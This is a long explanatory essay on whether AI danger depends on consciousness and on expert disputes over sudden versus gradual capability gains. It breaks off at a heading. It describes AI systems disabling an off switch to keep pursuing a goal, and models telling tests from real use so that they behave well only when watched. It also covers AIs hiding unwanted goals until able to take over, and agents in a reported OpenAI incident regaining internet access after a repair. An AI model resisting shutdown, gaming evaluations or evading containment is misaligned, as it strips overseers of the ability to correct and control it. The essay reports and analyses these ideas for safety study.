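The usual illustration is a robot that fetches coffee. Suppose its program compares plans, estimates how likely each is to end with a delivered coffee, and carries out the best one. If nobody interferes, the robot succeeds 99 times in 100. But one time in ten, somebody switches it off on the way, so simply setting out succeeds with a probability of 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89 per cent. A second plan is to disable the off switch first. The delay lowers the success rate from 99 to 97 per cent, but nobody can then switch the robot off, so the program picks this plan.

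This calculation has no term for fear of death or a wish to be free. The program compares 89 with 97, and those numbers would be the same if the robot were conscious. But the robot would leave the switch alone if nobody ever used it, because disabling it would then lose two percentage points and gain nothing. It would do the same if it could not reach the switch or had no information about it.

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that nobody has to build in an instinct for self-preservation, because staying switched on helps a machine achieve almost any objective. As he puts it, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Russell was replying to two well-known sceptics. Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, had argued that machines would have no such instinct unless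 people built one in. The psychologist Steven Pinker had complained that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that a program clever enough to subvert human society would understand the trouble it was causing. Russell granted that it might, but pointed out that understanding a problem is different from having the goal of avoiding it. Becoming a better driver, for example, doesn't make a self-driving car refuse to go to street numbers divisible by 17.

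However, resistance to shutdown is not inevitable. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, helps to show why. It studies a robot whose goal is to do whatever a human wants, but which is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human either allows it or presses the switch.

Suppose the robot calculates a 60 per cent chance that the action is worth 10 to the human and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth minus 8. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8, or 2.8 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits for a human who always judges correctly, the human will stop the action whenever it is harmful, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6, and the robot does better by leaving the off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, with a perfectly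 rational human, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the robot considers both benefit and harm possible.

The result weakens if the human makes mistakes. In this example, the robot should still wait unless the human is wrong more than about 35 per cent of the time. But if the robot is 95 per cent sure that the action is good, that threshold falls to about 4 per cent. As an example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer its passenger a big red off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) uses different mathematics and repeats the warning that a robot too certain of what people want has less reason to defer to them. Designers can therefore make a machine more or less willing to accept shutdown by changing its goal and its uncertainty about that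 goal, without knowing whether it is conscious.

### Goals without feelings

*The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, argues that a machine can have a goal without being conscious. Its example is a heat-seeking missile, whose flight is most simply explained by saying that it has the goal of hitting its target. The missile is dangerous to the people it is chasing even if it has no sense of purpose. The institute treats the fear of conscious machines, the fear of evil machines and the fixation on robots as three separate misconceptions, which newspapers often combine under a picture of an armed robot.

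A dangerous AI would not need malice either, for a similar reason. People who build a hydroelectric dam can flood an anthill without hating the ants. Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the institute, tells a version of this story in Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*.

The missile example is a good answer to the claim that machines can't have goals, but a missile is a poor model of the danger because it has only one way of reaching its target. The worry is about systems that can find another way when someone blocks the first, as OpenAI's agents did when they got back onto the internet after the company's repair.

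*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, also separates danger from experience. It argues that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. The book does not discuss machine consciousness, and its online supplement explains why in *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, which distinguishes understanding, the ability to model oneself, and subjective experience. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to be extremely good at the first two. Their best guess is that it would not need the third, much as a robot arm doesn't need the blood that a human arm does. They add that their argument does not depend on this guess, so on their account a conscious superintelligence would be just as deadly.

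Critics of the book mostly dispute points other than consciousness. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the book's central thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

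*Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, questions whether people should reason about AI as though it had agency and preferences. Its writer accepts that "a crafty sentient AI hellbent on destroying humanity" could succeed. Such an AI would be just as dangerous if it were not sentient, but the question about preferences is serious. The coffee robot has a single explicit goal because the example gives it one. Developers train a language model on vast amounts of text and then reward it for many kinds of behaviour, and they can't look up what goal, if any, it has ended up with. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether such models pursue stable goals across different situations.

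### What a model can tell about its own situation

The coffee robot disables its switch only if it has the information that it is a machine with a switch and that pressing the switch would stop it. This kind of self-knowledge does matter to the danger. It is part of situational awareness, the closest technical term to "becoming self-aware". Safety researchers worry about situational awareness mainly because a model that can tell a test from real use could behave well only in tests, and developers would learn little from the results.

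Researchers can measure a model's situational awareness by asking it about itself. Rudolf Laine and colleagues published more than 13,000 such questions in 2024. To answer some of them, a model has to recognise text it wrote, predict its own behaviour, or work out whether a message comes from a tester or an ordinary user. All 16 models they tested scored better than chance, but even the best scored far below the human baseline on some tasks.

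Another method is to show models records of conversations and ask which ones were tests. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues did this with 1,000 records from 61 sources. Given one test and one real conversation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the human comparison group reached 92 per cent. Researchers also look for unprompted remarks that a conversation may be a test. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, such remarks appeared in about 13 per cent of the conversations that an automated tester ran.

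These results fit a gradual change better than an awakening, since the models did better than chance on some tasks while failing others. In 2025, Maheep Chaudhary and colleagues looked for a moment of change more directly by measuring how clearly the internal activity of 15 open models, with 0.27 billion to 70 billion adjustable numbers, differed between tests and real use. This signal grew smoothly with model size. The study compared models by size, so it doesn't show whether the same holds across successive generations of the most advanced models. And a smoothly growing signal could still produce an abrupt change in behaviour once it became strong enough for a model to act on.

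In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report, written by an international panel of experts, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. This knowledge can be incomplete. The agents in the OpenAI incident knew they were taking a test, but most of them misjudged how the software would score it. Tests of situational awareness are too few, and too different from one another, to rule out a jump between two generations of models, but nobody has found a date on which a model gained it.

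### What researchers and the public believe

The most detailed evidence on how people connect consciousness with danger is in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and 825 American adults chosen to match the population by sex, age, ethnicity and political affiliation. They used "subjective experience" to mean both perceptions, such as sights and sounds, and feelings, such as pleasure and pain.

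Both groups thought it unlikely that AI already had subjective experience. The median researcher put the probability that such a system existed in 2024 at 1 per cent, and the median member of the public put it at 5 per cent. The medians rose to 25 and 30 per cent for 2034, and to 70 and 60 per cent for 2100. These rising figures do not show that respondents expected machines to wake up gradually, because someone who expected a sudden awakening on an unknown date would also give a higher probability for each later year.

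Dreksler and colleagues then asked whether AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it. Among the public, 59 per cent agreed and 14 per cent disagreed. Among the researchers, 46 per cent agreed and 25 per cent disagreed, although Tegmark's institute describes the conscious, evil robot as the scenario that AI researchers don't worry about.

They also asked which tasks an AI could do as well as a skilled human only if it had subjective experience.

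| Task | Public: needs experience (%) | AI researchers: needs experience (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Serve as a therapist | 68 | 43 |
| Act as a fair judge | 61 | 33 |
| Write a complex book | 56 | 34 |
| Make a film that resonates with people | 51 | 30 |
| Teach | 38 | 23 |
| Run a political campaign | 33 | 20 |
| Develop a scientific theory | 31 | 25 |
| Chat convincingly online | 31 | 21 |
| Accumulate vast wealth | 20 | 10 |

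This belief could make consciousness look like the point at which AI becomes dangerous. People who think only a being with feelings can judge fairly or understand another person's troubles will tend to see an unfeeling machine as a limited tool. If a machine then shows these abilities, they may conclude that it has begun to feel, and see the new ability and the supposed awakening as one event. For each task on the list, most researchers thought conscious experience was unnecessary, so most of them had less reason to make that connection.

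But the explanation covers only part of the public's answers. The abilities near the bottom of the table, such as making money, winning elections, doing science and persuading people online, would be the most useful to an AI taking control, and most of the public thought a machine could have them without feeling anything. Perhaps many people who called conscious AI more dangerous were thinking of motives rather than abilities, and assumed that a machine with feelings would also have its own wishes. The survey did not ask for their reasons. People could also agree that experience adds to the danger and still think an unconscious AI would be dangerous enough.

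The survey has other limits. Only 6.2 per cent of the invited researchers took part, though the invitation did not reveal that the subject was consciousness. Publishing in AI doesn't make someone an expert on the mind. And the survey took place two years before the incident at OpenAI, when far fewer people had seen AI agents carry out long tasks by themselves.

The nonprofit Sentience Institute has asked Americans the same questions about AI since 2021. Its *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) reports that about 17 per cent of 1,344 adults surveyed in November 2026 thought some existing AIs were sentient. The figure was 18 per cent in 2021, a difference within the margin of error. The share who saw AI as having emotions rose between 2021 and 2023, as ChatGPT and its competitors appeared, but had fallen back by 2026.

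Answers to such questions depend heavily on the wording. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024) asked 300 Americans to rate ChatGPT's capacity for experience on a scale, and about two-thirds chose a point above the lowest. Someone who thinks there is a small chance that ChatGPT feels something would count as a believer by that measure but would probably answer no in a yes-or-no poll.

Worry about AI grew over the five years in which belief in sentient AI stayed level, so it can't have grown because more people think machines have already woken up, though the expectation that they will might still contribute. Gault (2026), in *Americans Don’t Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It*, reported for 404 Media that more than 82 per cent of respondents believed sentient machines would harm humans, up from 69 per cent in 2021. The Sentience Institute release describes the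 worry as about AI generally, so the figure may not show a fear of sentience in particular. Gault also explains artificial general intelligence, the usual name for AI that matches people at most tasks, as "sentient machines". Readers would think that the heads of AI companies had predicted conscious machines within a few years, when they had predicted capable ones.

### Where consciousness could still matter

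Consciousness and capability might be connected. According to one influential theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once, which also helps with flexible problem-solving. If the theory is right, engineers who wanted only the problem-solving might create conscious experience by accident. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew up a list of indicators of consciousness from several such theories. They judged that no existing system was a strong candidate for consciousness, but found no obvious technical barrier to building one that met the indicators.

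If these theories are right, Heinlein's narrator was partly right too, and a very capable AI is more likely to be conscious than a simple one. A system could still acquire the indicators one at a time. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in 2022 that large neural networks might already be "slightly conscious", which describes a matter of degree rather than a sudden awakening. Other scientists think experience depends on being a living body, in which case no amount of computing power would produce it.

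Many people who take machine consciousness seriously worry mainly about harm to the AI itself. Caviola (2025), in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, points out that companies could run billions or trillions of copies of a system. If the copies could suffer and nobody recognised it, their suffering might exceed all the suffering humans have ever inflicted. Anthropic has begun to assess the possible welfare of its models. Yudkowsky and Soares also say it isn't silly to worry that people may be mistreating today's AI, although they leave the subject out of their argument that AI is dangerous.

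Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has called research on AI welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous". In an August 2025 essay, he argued that developers would soon be able to build AI that merely seems conscious, by combining fluent language, long memory, an empathetic personality and claims about its own feelings. He expected some users to become deeply attached to such systems and campaign for their rights, which would distract from the needs of people and animals. He did not expect this AI to emerge by itself, because companies would have to design it and could choose not to.

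The survey figures so far give his forecast only limited support. Belief in sentient AI did not rise between 2021 and 2026, although chatbot use grew enormously. But 17 per cent is about one American adult in six, and a committed minority could cause the harms he describes. Those harms could occur whether or not the minority is right about the machines, which is why Google's LaMDA could cause a public dispute in 2022 despite such weak evidence that it was sentient.

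Mistakenly believing that an AI is sentient could also make a dangerous AI harder to control. Caviola suggests that people who hold this belief might oppose attempts to correct the AI's values as brainwashing, or demand freedoms for it that a misaligned system could abuse. A misaligned AI might encourage the belief to gain those freedoms. But he also warns that people who fail to recognise an AI's sentience might wrong it by altering its preferences or monitoring its memories without consent. Developers use much the same measures to keep AI systems safe. Changing a model's goals could therefore wrong it if it is sentient, but the original goals would be equally dangerous to everyone else whether or not it is.

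## The expert dispute over sudden and gradual gains in capability

Developers can correct an AI's goals only if they notice the problem while they can still fix it. How long they would have depends on how AI capabilities grow. Since 2008, researchers who agree that a capable AI with the wrong goals could kill everyone have argued about whether such an AI would arrive after years of obvious upheaval or almost without warning. They draw on economics, evolution and nuclear physics, and rarely mention consciousness.

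### One machine or a whole economy

Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, held the 2008 debate on a blog. Scott Alexander, a blogger who read it as it appeared, summarises it in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Hanson thought AI would change the world gradually, as the Industrial Revolution did. One inventor's gears went into another's steam engine, and the steam engine made railways possible. Such inventions transformed Britain over decades, with no single day on which it industrialised.

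Yudkowsky expected something much closer to Good's intelligence explosion. Once researchers had built a roughly human-like AI, they could run it on more hardware and it could help improve itself. He thought these two effects together would take it far beyond human ability, and that the process might take anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting.

Much of the disagreement was about where the improvements would accumulate. Hanson pictured thousands of firms making small discoveries and buying, copying or learning from one another's, so that no firm would get far ahead. Yudkowsky pictured one project improving its own system faster than anyone outside could copy it. An AI with bad goals would find it much harder to take over in Hanson's scenario, because it would face many other AIs of nearly equal ability. In Yudkowsky's, it might have no serious opposition.

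Neither forecast has been fully accurate. Hanson expected the first human-level machines to be detailed copies of particular human brains running on computers, but research on copying brains has fallen far behind machine learning. In an online exchange, Yudkowsky said that he had been wrong too, because events had gone even further from Hanson's expectations than his own forecasts had (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). His examples included AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, and GPT-3, an OpenAI model that could write on almost any subject. But people designed and enlarged those systems. None rebuilt itself, so they did not test the most important part of his forecast.

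### Christiano's test

Paul Christiano, who had taken over the gradual side of the argument, proposed a test based on world economic growth in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". Under this test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He also expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

An economy that doubles in *n* years grows at a yearly rate of 2^(1/*n*) − 1, which is about 19 per cent for a doubling in four years.

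| World output doubles in | Growth per year | Place in the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 23 years | 3% | Roughly the present rate |
| 14 years | 5% | Yudkowsky's expectation until the end |
| 8 years | 9% | Christiano expects this before the first two-year doubling |
| 4 years | 19% | Christiano's mark of a slow takeoff |
| 2 years | 41% | |
| 1 year | 100% | Must not come first if takeoff is slow |

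World economic growth of 9 per cent a year would roughly match China's in its boom decades, and growth of 19 per cent would be obviously extraordinary.

Christiano argues that people can usually build a worse version of a machine before they can build a good one, and that a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would still change the world a great deal. He concludes that weaker AIs would be transforming industry long before anyone had one that could take over. Alexander supports this with a graph of British output, in which even the Industrial Revolution looks like a smooth curve. He also reports that Christiano gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

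Yudkowsky thought Christiano's essay misdescribed his position. Christiano had written that in a fast takeoff growth would go from 3 per cent a year to 3,000 per cent without stopping at 30. Yudkowsky replied that on his main forecast "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". In that scenario, the economy would grow by about 22 per cent over four years, well short of doubling, and everyone would be dead before a year of extreme growth could be recorded.

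Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay ordinary because so much of the economy depends on regulatory approval. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, he argued, but getting approval to sell it takes months. Similarly, an AI that could drive well might destroy the world before regulators allowed it on the road. Christiano thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to let AI build better factories, solar panels, robots and mining equipment.

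Yudkowsky identified a real weakness in using world output as the test. Output reflects what AI can do only after companies have bought it, learned to use it and obtained their licences, so ability could grow a long way, smoothly or in jumps, without showing up. But his own forecast has a worse problem, which Christiano raised repeatedly. If growth is ordinary until the end, no economic figure published before then could count in Yudkowsky's favour, and nobody could collect on a bet afterwards. Christiano argued that Yudkowsky should not claim events had vindicated him unless he said beforehand what he expected to see.

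### Chimpanzees and humans

Both men kept returning to the evolution of human intelligence, in which a small change in the brain seems to have had enormous effects. By Alexander's figures, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, and roughly quadrupled again from chimpanzees to humans. The first increase produced a somewhat cleverer ape, while the second led to mathematics, guns and spaceships. If AI developers also keep multiplying the size of their systems, most increases might bring modest gains, but one might produce a machine that could conquer the world.

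Alexander uses human evolution to estimate how quickly AI might go from chimpanzee level to human level, though he calls the comparison forced. About seven million years separate humans from their common ancestor with chimpanzees, which is 1.4 per cent of the 500 million years since complex animals became common. The same share of the history of AI, counted from the 1950s, is about one year. A chimpanzee-level AI probably couldn't double the world's output, so reaching human level a year later would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's test.

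Christiano answered that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction rather than usefulness. A talent for physics did little to help them survive or breed, so simple changes that would have made them much better at science could go unused for millions of years. AI developers want useful machines and would adopt such changes as soon as they found them. Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years before hiring a sales department. Sales then rise sharply, but only because management had overlooked something that most companies do from the start.

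AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence) points out another difficulty with the comparison. Humans may owe more of their success to language and to the inventions that groups pass on than to the individual brain. A person who grew up without other people's knowledge wouldn't build a spaceship either.

Yudkowsky thought it didn't matter what evolution had been selecting for. Natural selection shaped human brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, yet the same brains could build nuclear power stations. He inferred that some small changes in design must bring very wide abilities, and that AI developers might come across one. This is a good argument that a jump is possible. But to rebut Christiano, he also needs to establish that developers would reach the jump before they had built and sold a long series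 of weaker systems, and the argument doesn't do that. Alexander ended up thinking that the comparison between chimpanzees and humans deserved little weight.

### Chain reactions

Christiano regarded nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to his rule that worse versions come first. In a chain reaction, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons from each split that go on to split another atom. If a reactor starts with 1,000 neutrons and has a factor of 0.999, practically none are left after 10,000 rounds. A design with a factor 0.2 per cent higher, at 1.001, would have about 22 million.

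Christiano claimed that AI would be mediocre at improving itself before it became very good at it. Yudkowsky accepted that order but thought the two stages might be only a month or even an hour apart. As an example, he pointed out that the physicists in Chicago who built the first self-sustaining nuclear reactor had an almost self-sustaining one an hour earlier.

Alexander couldn't find anything in AI research that corresponds to the loss of neutrons, which the analogy requires. A reactor below the threshold dies down because neutrons escape or go to waste, but even a slow researcher who finds one improvement a year keeps it and has two the next year. Alexander also noted that OpenAI's early coding assistant, Codex, was probably already making AI research a little easier in 2021, and superintelligence had not followed within days. For a sudden jump in capability, AI's help would have to start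 small, barely grow for a long time, and then quickly become enough to do everything.

Christiano's own account includes a lot of acceleration. He imagined AI first making the whole field of AI research twice as fast, then doubling its speed again after six months, and again after three. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, research reaches 32 times its original speed after a little over 23 months, with the rise from 8 times to 32 times taking only the last ten weeks. This growth is continuous, but it would look like a jump to anyone who stopped paying attention for a few months near the end. Whether the intervals would shrink like this depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

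He had another reason to expect that people would see the process coming. He expected AI to overtake humans as the main source of AI progress when it could improve AI about as fast as they could, with a doubling time of around a year. He asked why it would overtake them only when it could double its ability in ten seconds. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure real progress in AI well enough to say when a machine was contributing as much as people were, and asked what the vertical axis of the graph would be.

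### Crowded fields and secrets

Christiano's case for gradual growth also relies on the profit motive. If a company could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, he argued, then six months earlier half that sum would have bought an AI that could transform the world without taking it over, and six months of enormous profits would have been reason enough for somebody to try. When many developers compete, they make the easy improvements as they go, so nobody is likely to find a huge one that everyone else missed. He attributed AlphaGo's sudden gain to a lack of earlier competition, since a large laboratory had taken over a problem that individual programmers had been working on. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total spending on AI research rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

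Yudkowsky objected that this works only if everybody has already guessed where the important discovery lies. He borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's idea of "secrets", facts that people could find out but that few have. His examples were the Wright brothers, who accounted for a tiny share of the world's spending on developing transport in 1903, and AlphaGo, which a small team with access to Google's chips built while other companies spent billions on other software. He thought somebody might likewise spend a billion dollars on the crucial approach to AI before anybody else had spent a hundred million, even with trillions going into neighbouring approaches. He also argued that a product that is almost good enough doesn't always earn almost as much as one that is, and asked where to find the earlier company that had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and 10 per cent of Amazon's value.

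Some people expect a jump because once a company has one human-level AI, it can run a great many copies the next day. AI Impacts replies that this is true of all software. When a better music player comes out, millions of people can install it at once, but most of them already have one that is only slightly worse. Copying can spread the effects of a jump quickly, but it can't cause one unless the new system is far better than the software it replaces.

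One of Christiano's forecasts suggests that he overestimated the effect of competition. In 2021 he predicted that Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use, would lose its huge margins to rivals and do worse than other companies exposed to AI. Nvidia instead became the world's most valuable company. Other chipmakers could see its profits, but for years none took much of its business. Still, Nvidia's lead was visible to everyone, and the fact that it lasted doesn't show that a company can pull ahead suddenly.

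### A missing ingredient

Yudkowsky suspected that general intelligence has a core and that the AI systems of 2021 lacked it. He thought they had learned an immense number of shallow patterns, which made them good at anything with enough training examples. Whoever found the core would have a new kind of machine. He compared this to the Wright brothers, who built the first aeroplane that flew rather than enlarging one that didn't.

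Christiano saw no reason to expect a secret of that sort, because earlier successes in AI had come from many modest ideas and a lot of computing power. AI Impacts adds that even if intelligence turned out to be simple, few of the many simple things people have invented caused a big jump. It found the arguments for a large jump unconvincing but treats the question as open.

Readers of Alexander's post disagreed about GPT-3 even when they accepted the same measurements. One reader pointed out that on a standard measure of how well models predict text, OpenAI's models had continued an old trend. The writer Gwern answered that one could not tell from the trend line what a model would be able to do at any point along it. Alexander's own example is an AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15 looks the same on a graph of tripling IQ as the year it goes from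 66 to 200, but the first leads to a paper in a minor journal and the second changes everything.

Christiano told Yudkowsky to name any effect of AI he cared about, such as the jobs AI does or the money people pay for it, and he would predict gradual growth in it. Yudkowsky cared about whether an AI could kill everyone, and he thought the answer would change from no to yes with no stages in between. This disagreement is hard to settle with more data on trends, because deaths from an AI takeover would stay at zero until the takeover happened, and then nobody would be left to record the change.

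Alexander thought Christiano had the stronger case overall, though Yudkowsky had moved opinion towards his own view. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a slow takeoff at 69 per cent, about four points lower than before the debate. In a small survey on a scale from 1 (strongly favouring Christiano) to 9 (strongly favouring Yudkowsky), the median rose from 5 to 7.

### Why "slow takeoff" misleads outsiders

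Suppose world output grows by 3 per cent one year, then by 8, 15, 20, 25 and 30 per cent, and then doubles in the seventh year. This is a slow takeoff because output had already more than doubled over the four years before that. Even so, annual growth has risen from 3 to 100 per cent in six years.

In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Alexander compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which has no vertical jumps but is too steep for anyone to want to ski down. The article discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who considers "slow takeoff" a misnomer. Davidson predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and that clearly superhuman AI would follow within another year.

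A slow takeoff can also bring large changes sooner. The first heading in Christiano's essay is "Slower takeoff means faster progress", because in his account weak AI transforms the economy before strong AI exists. Yudkowsky thought this wording was misleading. He said that people who expect a slow takeoff often also expect the strongest AI to arrive later, so the changes may come well before superintelligence and still be many years away.

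In this debate, "slow" means slower than a few hours or months, whereas outsiders imagine decades in which schools, courts and parliaments catch up. A slow takeoff could still be dangerous. A few years' warning would let researchers test AIs slightly weaker than the dangerous ones and give governments a chance to act, but many companies and countries would be acting at once, with nobody in charge. One of Alexander's readers found Christiano's slow scenario more frightening than a fast one, because plans would keep going out of date and fairly stupid AI systems might kill people before any superintelligence arrived. In a fast takeoff, the first developer would have far more control, but it would have had to solve the safety problems in advance, without a nearly dangerous system to practise on.

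### The dispute in 2026

Yudkowsky and Christiano spent much of their exchange looking for something to bet on, and eventually settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for gifted school pupils. Yudkowsky thought it slightly more likely than Christiano did that an AI would win gold there by the middle of the decade. In July 2025, models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, argues that this revealed little about progress, since the five were no harder than problems AI could already solve and the sixth was far beyond any system at the time. The result slightly favours Yudkowsky, but fast, steady progress would have produced it just as well as a jump.

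Christiano's remarks about coding are a better check. He expected bad coding assistants, then slightly less bad ones, and guessed that income from Codex would soon reach a level under $10 million a year and then double annually. Even starting from $10 million in 2021, that gives only $320 million by 2026. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Anthropic's coding agent alone was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year. Christiano was right about the order of events, since programmers used weaker assistants for years first, but he badly underestimated how fast income would grow. Yudkowsky deserves little credit for this, because he had said that neither five years of stagnation nor a massive leap within two years would greatly surprise him.

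In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with what happened over 18 months and found that forecasters with excellent records in geopolitics had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still predicted slower progress than occurred, and those who were too optimistic were mostly heads of AI companies. Progress that is faster than predicted is not necessarily a discontinuity, since forecasters may have misjudged the rate of gradual progress.

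Yudkowsky still thinks that humanity will get no second try. In their 2025 book, he and Soares argue that the main difficulty is the gap between the time before an AI is able to kill everyone and the time after. Engineers can do all their testing in the first period, but their methods have to work in the second, when they could not recover from a failure. The argument assumes a point of no return, which AI could pass even if its capabilities grew along a smooth curve. A reader who agrees with Christiano about the shape of the curve could still accept the argument, though slower growth would give engineers more chances to study systems close to that point.

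*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), describes a future in which AI improves step by step but extremely fast. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI, and Alexander is the blogger who summarised the earlier debates. AI does more and more of the work of AI research, so each generation arrives sooner than the last, without anyone having to discover a missing ingredient. During 2027 it goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence. That would leave the economy very little time for a four-year doubling, so this future would probably count as fast by Christiano's test.

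Many readers took 2027 for a firm prediction. The team later added a note explaining that it had been the single most likely year, while their medians, the dates by which they thought the event as likely as not to have happened, were somewhat later. They have revised their views several times since:

- In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. At that rate the takeoff would last from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. By July, new data had raised the figure to about 75 per cent.
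- In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He meant the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened their forecasts slightly and added new methods, because people disagreed so widely about how to extend the old trend.
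- In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed things down. At that point a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers working without it.

The November revision follows from an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration due to AI. That would put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, though they doubted that these would change the conclusion. If the estimate is roughly right, the feedback that Christiano described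 has begun at one company while the world economy is still growing at about its usual rate, which both men's accounts allow for at this stage.

Another group of researchers accepts rapid progress in AI but disputes how quickly it can change the world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI is more like electricity or the internet than a new species. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) plots this position on a chart whose axes are how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles to a capable machine having an effect.

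According to Kapoor and colleagues, many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics believe superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. At the opposite extreme, some people treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues take both the technology and the obstacles seriously. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years, so they want to find out how to make testing faster without making it worse.

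They also doubt that current AI can take over AI research. Models have improved quickly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, but much less at open-ended ones. When the group had AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. These findings need not contradict METR's estimate, because AI could double a laboratory's pace by doing the checkable work while people still choose the questions and judge the answers. The November forecast for 2027 requires AI to soon take over those human tasks too.

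Kapoor and colleagues emphasise much the same delays that Yudkowsky described in 2021, when he complained about vaccines and self-driving cars. They conclude that society will change at the speed of its institutions, whereas he concluded that the economy would look normal until an AI no longer needed anyone's permission. Evidence of slow adoption fits both views, so it can't settle their disagreement over whether an AI could become strong enough to bypass those institutions. Kapoor and colleagues also want society to become more resilient in case efforts to give AI the right goals fail.

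The experts disagree less about precautions. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor (2025) and members of the AI 2027 team agreed that nobody has solved the problem of giving AI the right goals and that AI should not control critical systems by itself. They also wanted independent audits of developers, and governments able to detect an AI improving itself without supervision.

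### How close the sudden view comes to the awakening story

In Yudkowsky's forecast, as in the awakening story, life goes on as usual, hardly anyone outside a laboratory has reason to worry, and then everything is over very quickly. Anyone who read only the line about everybody falling over dead in three seconds would naturally think of Skynet. The idea of a missing ingredient is even closer to the awakening story. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander describes it as an insight that turns "mere brute-force pattern matchers" into "true intelligence", and a newspaper could easily report such an insight as the moment the machine woke up.

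The cause is different, however. Skynet turns on its operators when it becomes self-aware, though its ability has been growing in the same way for weeks. In Yudkowsky's account, the machine becomes able to keep improving itself, or to defeat human resistance, much as the reactor in Chicago became able to sustain a reaction. It never needs to have experiences, and it doesn't acquire a new will. It may have had the same unwanted goals for months and hidden them while it was too weak to act.

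In Christiano's scenario, AI doesn't suddenly wake up, and people have plenty of warning. This is less like *Terminator 2* than *R.U.R.*, in which people depend on robots for years before the robots revolt.

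## What growth models and measurements say about sudden jumps

Good argued that machines would design better machines, but he didn't say how fast. Later researchers have tried to work out the speed, first with a simple ratio and then with a model whose most important number can in principle be estimated from data. In both, AI can improve explosively without a sudden jump. Measurements of real systems are harder to interpret, because the same improvement can look gradual or abrupt depending on how testers score it.

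### Bostrom's ratio

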